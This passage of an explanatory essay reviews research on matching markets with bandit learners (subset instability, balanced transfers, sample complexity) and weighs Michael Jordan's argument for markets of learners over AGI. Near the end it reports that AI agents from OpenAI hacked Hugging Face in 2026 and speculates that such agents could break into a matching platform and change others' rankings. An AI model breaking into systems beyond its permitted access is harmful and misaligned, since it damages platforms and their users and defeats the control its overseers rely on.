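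While the platform is still learning, it can't expect exact stability. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore measure how far an outcome is from it, by what they call subset instability:

Subset instability = the maximum, over all groups S, of (the most that S could create by matching among themselves − what the members of S now receive)

Three outcomes in the example give these figures:

| Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives | Arm A receives | Arm B receives | Matching | Shortfall in total value | Subset instability |
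|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1–A, 2–B | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1–B, 2–A | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1–B, 2–A | 0 | 0 |

The second outcome has the right matching but pays arm A too little. Player 1 and arm A receive 6 together but could create 10 by leaving, a gain of 4. A measure based only on total value would not detect this. Subset instability also equals the smallest subsidy that would make the outcome stable. Here, the platform would have to pay player 1 and arm A an extra 4 between them. Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret this subsidy as the cost of keeping participants from leaving for a competitor that already knows everyone's preferences.

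The platform computes an upper confidence bound on how much each participant values each possible partner, then chooses the matching and payments that would be stable if these bounds were the true values. The bounds overestimate the value any breakaway group could create, so the outcome can be unstable only if the chosen pairs are worth less than predicted. The instability is at most the combined width of those pairs' confidence intervals, and the platform gets new data on exactly those pairs.

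If M participants, counting both sides, take part in every round, total instability is at most of order M^(3/2) √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The limit doesn't depend on Δ, and the average instability per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. But doubling the size of the market multiplies the limit by about 2.8, so the limit per participant rises. The platform can avoid this if participants fall into a fixed number of known types, with identical preferences within each type, because it can then apply what it learns from one participant to others. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the feedback is honest.

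They also adapt the measure to markets without payments between participants, such as dating, and criticise stable regret there because a tiny change in preferences can switch the stable matching and make regret jump. Under their measure, the 2020 UCB method has a limit of order M^(3/2) √T, which again doesn't depend on Δ. But low instability doesn't mean that everyone does well, because subset instability measures the incentive to leave a match. In the 2020 example where player 1's gap was only 0.01, player 2 loses a full unit of reward per round when both players get the wrong arms. Only player 1 has another arm that would accept it, so a subsidy of 0.01 to player 1 makes the matching stable.

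### Regret, stability and fairness

Cen and Shah (2022), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, studied whether a platform can do right by everyone. In their model both sides learn, and the platform applies the 2020 UCB method to both. They set four goals:

- Every matching is stable under the reported bounds.
- Every participant on either side has optimal regret of order log T.
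- The outcome is fair, which means that it never gives some participants low regret and others high regret.
- The total payoff is at least a fixed fraction of the maximum.

"Regret, Stability & Fairness in Matching Markets with Bandit Learners", by Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah, proves that without costs or payments, stability can't guarantee low optimal regret, fairness or high social welfare. Everyone's pessimal regret, which is measured against their worst stable match, still stays logarithmic. Cen and Shah worry that a platform could cite such an impossibility result to excuse treating some users badly.

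Part of this conflict would exist even without learning, because a platform that knew every preference still couldn't always choose a stable matching that was best for both sides. The best stable matching for the players is the worst one for the arms. Kong and Li's result is consistent with this, because they count only the players' regret and allow unstable matchings during exploration.

Cen and Shah's main remedy is a balanced transfer, in which whoever values a match more pays their partner half the difference. If a player values a match at 10 and the arm values it at 4, the player pays 3 and both end up with 7. Since partners always share equally, the two in the most valuable pair are each other's first choice. Once they are matched, the same holds for the most valuable pair among the rest, and so on. The market therefore has only one stable matching, so optimal and pessimal regret are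 equal. Cen and Shah prove that the platform then achieves all four goals, with a total payoff of at least half the maximum.

In the payments example, balanced transfers produce the first outcome, in which player 1 and arm A get 5 each and player 2 and arm B get 1 each. Cen and Shah count this outcome as stable, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues give it an instability of 2. Player 2 and arm A could create 8 together, but the transfer rule would give each of them 4, and arm A already has 5. If they could bargain freely, player 2 could offer arm A 6 and keep 2, and both would gain. Cen and Shah's result therefore requires a platform that can enforce the transfer rule on pairs who would like to leave.

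They get a similar result with prices that are the same for every buyer, but without the guarantee on total payoff. Not every charge helps, because if each participant must spend effort or money equal to the full value of its match, nobody gains from any match and every matching is stable. The platform can then pursue any aim without losing participants.

An outcome in which everyone has high regret would count as fair. Regret is also measured against what a participant could get after paying, so a player can have low regret and still be worse off than in a market without transfers. Balanced transfers depend on reported preferences, which gives participants a reason to understate how much they want a match. Cen and Shah don't study such misreporting, and they present the rules as illustrations rather than recommendations.

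### Both sides learning, and preferences that change

Without payments, low optimal regret still depends largely on one side knowing its preferences. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes the results on optimal regret as focused mainly on one-sided uncertainty and specific market structures. The algorithms above rely on one side's knowledge. Liu and colleagues' players avoid an arm because they know whom it prefers, and Kong and Li's players treat a rejection as final. If a worker rejected an employer while still learning which employers were good, the employer could be wrong to give up on that worker.

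In *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, Pagare, Bandyopadhyay and Juneja (2025) study learning by both sides. They argue that regret-minimising algorithms switch partners too often for practical use. Their platform instead tests one pair at a time until it can announce a stable matching with at most a chosen probability δ of error. They ask how few tests this takes.

When only the players have to learn, each player needs to compare its stable arm just with arms that are free or would prefer that player to their own partner. In the 2020 example with the gap of 0.01, both arms prefer player 1, so player 2's preferences don't matter and the platform should spend every test on player 1. For normally distributed rewards with a variance of one, the lower bound is about (8/Δ²) log(1/δ) tests, where Δ is the gap and δ is the risk of error. For a 5% risk, that is roughly 240,000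 tests.

Pagare and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches the lower bound, including its constant, as δ approaches zero. They have no such proof for learning by both sides, but they give a lower bound, a heuristic argument and experiments in which the algorithm comes close to the bound. They also assume that the stable matching is unique, since several stable matchings would make the calculation much harder. This assumption may be less restrictive than it looks, because earlier work they cite shows that markets with random preferences and unequal numbers on the two sides usually have only one stable matching.

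Nearly all of these results also assume that average rewards never change. Jagadeesan and colleagues let different participants arrive in each round but keep each pair's value fixed. In the last stage of Kong and Li's algorithm, a player moves on only when an arm rejects it, so an employer would stay with a worker whose quality had fallen sharply. Ghosh and colleagues let players' preferences drift slowly in a 2022 paper, but, as Kong and Li point out, only in markets where all arms rank the players the same way.

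## How far the research supports markets as an alternative to AGI

### How Jordan has used the theorems

In his talks, Jordan presents competing bandits as an example of the research he would like to see, not as evidence about AGI. In his 2020 talk *The Decision-Making Side of Data Science*, which doesn't mention AGI, he returned to the problem of sending everyone to the same restaurant or street. The two topics he worked through in detail were competing bandits and how to limit false discoveries in an endless series of statistical tests. One slide illustrates the competing bandits theorem with a bear and a human who want the same arms. If the bear explores more, the human may have higher regret.

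The slides make the theorem look stronger than it is. They measure regret against a player's "stable match" but omit that the guarantee covers only the player-pessimal matching. They also state without qualification that no single player has an incentive to deviate, which the paper proves only approximately and only for markets with one stable matching. A listener could easily conclude that learning leads a matching market to its best outcome.

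Three years later, Jordan used the same theorem in a talk, *An Alternative View on AI*, that did criticize the ambitions behind AGI. He described a "1950s AI perspective" in which engineers build intelligent, autonomous machines and expect great things to follow. He responded that intelligence belongs to groups as much as to individuals, and that autonomy should be "a secondary goal at best". He then presented competing bandits as one of several short research topics, with the theorem on a single slide that does not compare a market with an AGI.

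*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) does not discuss competing bandits or cite any papers on them. Its main examples are a music market, the trade in personal data, and contracts between a buyer and a better-informed seller.

The 2023 slides illustrate such contracts with drug approval. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing it. If approval is worth $200 million, a company that tests a useless drug loses $10 million on average (0.05 × 200 − 20). If approval is worth $2 billion, the company gains $80 million on average, so it has an incentive to submit useless drugs. Jordan and his co-authors proved that a contract removes this incentive only if its payoffs are "e-values", meaning that each dollar staked returns at most one dollar on average when the drug is useless. If useless drugs pass 5% of the time, the reward can be at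 most 20 times the stake, or $400 million here.

In the data example, a platform sells its users' data to other companies and adds noise to protect privacy. More noise attracts users but lowers the price buyers will pay, so the platform has to balance the two.

Both examples depend on information that somebody has a reason to hide. Jordan points out that this kind of uncertainty doesn't go away as the sample grows. In competing bandits, however, a player who tries an arm often enough learns its average reward. This difference may be why the essay doesn't need competing bandits.

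### Learning and competition in one theory

Getting from the theorems to Jordan's conclusion takes three separate claims:

- Researchers can analyse learning and competition together.
- Markets of learners serve people well.
- Such markets are a better goal for engineers than AGI.

The theorems clearly support the claim about analysis. They show how quickly regret grows when players learn and compete at once, and how one player's small gap can cause another's large loss, which a theory of a single learner would not cover.

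In High Signal's podcast interview *AI at Planetary Scale*, Jordan used ducks to explain why competition changes what counts as a good decision. Suppose one person throws two breadcrumbs a minute into one end of a pond, and another throws one a minute into the other end. A lone duck should always go to the richer end, but real ducks go to the poorer end about a third of the time, which works better when many ducks compete. If 99 ducks all go to the richer end, they share two crumbs a minute. If 33 of them go to the other end, the flock shares three, and each duck gets 50% more. Nobody has to direct them, because each duck can choose at random, going to the poorer end a third of the time.

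### Whether such markets serve people well

Low stable regret doesn't guarantee that people do well. If the stable matching pays workers very little, everyone can have zero regret while workers remain badly off. Jordan and his co-authors have studied welfare more directly in two papers on competing companies, and both contain a warning.

*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that compete for users. Each platform commits to a bandit algorithm for making recommendations. Each user then picks a platform and stays with it. A platform with more users collects more data, so it learns faster.

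Competition does not necessarily force both platforms to use the best algorithm. Suppose that the best algorithm would earn each user 90 if everyone joined the same platform, but 50 for a user who was there alone. A platform that already has all the users can keep them with an algorithm that earns each of them only 60, because a user who left alone for an empty rival would earn at most 50. They would all gain by moving together to a rival with the best algorithm, but each user decides separately. Under the paper's assumptions, users can earn any amount from 50 to 90 in equilibrium, but no less than 50.

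Regulators might respond by making the platforms share their data. This removes the larger platform's advantage but encourages free-riding. When a platform tries an uncertain option, everyone benefits from the data, but the user who gets the recommendation bears the risk. Users therefore prefer a platform that leaves the experiments to others, and the platforms explore too little. Jagadeesan and colleagues constructed examples with two arms in which users always get less than the best possible result if both platforms use the same algorithm in equilibrium.

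The other warning is that better predictions can leave users worse off. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three companies that each predict a yes-or-no answer for every user. The true answer is "yes" for 60% of users. Each user goes to a company that predicts their answer correctly, if there is one, and each company wants as many users as possible.

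At first the companies can't tell users apart. Later, better data lets them divide the users into two equal groups, where "yes" is right for 40% of group 1 and 80% of group 2.

| | No information | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error for one company | 40% | 30% |
| What the three companies predict | Two "yes", one "no" | Group 1: two "no", one "yes"; group 2: three "yes" |
| Users whom no company predicts correctly | 0% | 10% |

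Without information, a company would get a third of the market by joining the other two in predicting "yes", but 40% by predicting "no", so it serves the minority. With better data, a company that predicted "no" for group 2 would win only 20% of that group, less than the third it would get by predicting "yes". All three therefore predict "yes", and no company predicts correctly for a fifth of group 2 (a tenth of all users).

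In general, with m companies and two possible answers, some company serves the minority in a group only if that minority makes up more than 1/m of the group. In this example, either six companies or perfect data would be enough to serve everyone. The harm comes from data good enough to make the companies agree but not to make them right. In the paper's simulations with image-recognition tasks, features from better pretrained networks sometimes led to worse results for users.

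The result depends heavily on users knowing which company is right for them. If they chose at random among the same predictions, their average error would fall from about 47% to 33% as the data improved. The warning therefore applies best to services where people can quickly see which answer suits them, such as search engines, and less well to medical advice.

These papers study companies competing for users, whereas in competing bandits, players compete for arms. They show that competition and better learning aren't enough to make a market of learners serve people well, though they don't show that such markets generally fail.

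### United Masters and a market of AI agents

Jordan's main example of a working market is United Masters, an American music company. He sits on its board and advised on the design of its market, which connects musicians, listeners and brands. When a brand such as the National Basketball Association uses a song, the musician earns money immediately. Other brands can see how the audience reacts and may approach the same musician.

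In the essay, Jordan says that the company has signed over 1.5 million musicians. On the High Signal podcast, he put the number at 3 million and said that some tens of thousands were earning something like a salary. Even if these figures are right, only a small share of the musicians make a living this way. The figures come from Jordan, who sits on the company's board, and he doesn't compare the musicians' income with what they would have earned elsewhere.

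United Masters doesn't test the theorems either. Jordan describes its AI as data analysis, such as finding songs similar to one that did well on a brand's website, and neither account mentions a matching-bandit algorithm. A song also isn't scarce in the way an arm is, because a hundred brands can use it at once. It is more like the film that a website can safely recommend to everyone than the restaurant that fills up. The company does show how people might earn money from their work in a market, whereas the 2020 model leaves out payments.

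Jordan worries that a streaming platform has a strong incentive to replace musicians with generative AI. He believes that most people want to hear music made by humans. If he is wrong, a market that efficiently gives listeners what they want will match many of them with AI-generated music. The matching theorems include no safeguard for musicians, since a player's regret depends only on its own rewards.

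*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a Microsoft simulation that comes closer to a market of artificial participants. Language-model agents act for synthetic consumers and businesses. The agents search for trading partners, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. Researchers can measure how much the participants gain and whether biased or manipulated agents make poor choices.

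Experiments of this kind can test behavior that the theorems exclude by assumption. A player in the 2020 model learns about an arm only from its rewards, so a persuasive sales message has no effect on the player. The theorems also assume that players follow a fixed rule such as UCB, which a language model may not do.

### Whether markets are a better goal than AGI

Jordan has kept to his position through the events of 2026. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an October interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Cerf (2026) suggested to Jordan that he considered superintelligence an absurd concept. Jordan replied that it was "not absurd" but "a science-fiction term", and a very harmful one when it dominates public debate. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem*, a late-November podcast by Scaling Theory, he argued that a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little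 sense because people keep much of what they know to themselves, for privacy or competitive advantage.

This is probably Jordan's best argument for markets, because it applies even if machines are very intelligent. No training data contains the lowest price a seller would accept this afternoon, and the seller has a good reason to hide it. A more intelligent buyer might guess better, but the seller would still have a reason to hide the price.

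Jordan also has experimental evidence that a model trained on a huge amount of data can give a precise but wrong answer to a particular question. He and his colleagues tested AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. They used an odds ratio, which equals 1 if there is no association, to measure whether disordered stretches of a protein tend to occur with certain chemical modifications. Jordan told High Signal that some 200 million predicted structures gave a ratio of about 3.5 with a tiny margin of error, while the true value was between 2 and 3. His team's method can correct the error with perhaps a hundred reliable measurements.

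A powerful model may still need local data, and prices or contracts to get people to share what they know. But this is not a reason to prefer markets to AGI, since an AGI could use all of these. It could order laboratory measurements, run the matching platform, or bid in the market on someone's behalf. The theorems on competing bandits would apply to it as they do to any other player, because they depend on the rule a player follows, not on the player's intelligence.

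A preference for markets also does not show that AGI is infeasible. Jordan made a similar claim separately, in a February 2025 speech reported by HEC Paris, when he called the race to build the biggest language model "not feasible" and warned that it would "ruin us". The matching theorems have no bearing on that claim, and AI progress since then counts against it.

In November 2026, a mathematician using Anthropic's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. His former colleague Yann LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny kind of superintelligence.

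LeCun has a point about how uneven these abilities are. Still, the proof required abstraction and reasoning, the abilities that were missing from Jordan's 2019 example of a city's food supply. Machines with such abilities are now much harder to dismiss as science fiction. The proof matters less for Jordan's argument about local knowledge, because mathematics needs no private information. It also doesn't settle whether the AI companies can earn back what they spend. Jordan told Cerf that a personal assistant wouldn't justify the expense, and that customers might abandon OpenAI and Anthropic for Chinese models they can run themselves.

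In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Jordan mainly blamed "bad engineering practices". He said OpenAI had let the agents act freely and encouraged the behaviour, whereas chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. He called the industry's appeals for a slowdown "theater".

If he is right about the experiments, ordinary discipline could have prevented the break-in, and we don't need to assume that the agents wanted to destroy anyone. But bad practice explains only how the agents got the opportunity. They also had the ability to use it. Chemical engineers are careful because the chemicals are dangerous, and the same carelessness with agents will do more damage as their ability grows.

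Jordan proposes designing the whole system and treating the model as one part of it. He told High Signal that Amazon was building language models to help sellers with questions such as how much stock to keep. In the essay, he points out that chemical and electrical engineers built large systems from modules, which let them find and repair a fault in one part. He expects markets to create work for auditors, brokers and insurers, and to give regulators places to step in. This is a plausible reason to think a market would be easier to control than a single all-purpose system. But he admits that "we are winging it" and that AI is still far from having such design principles.

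A market of AI agents would need those principles too. In the competing-bandits models, the worst a player can do is choose arms strategically or submit a false ranking. An agent that can hack Hugging Face might also break into the matching platform and change everyone else's rankings.
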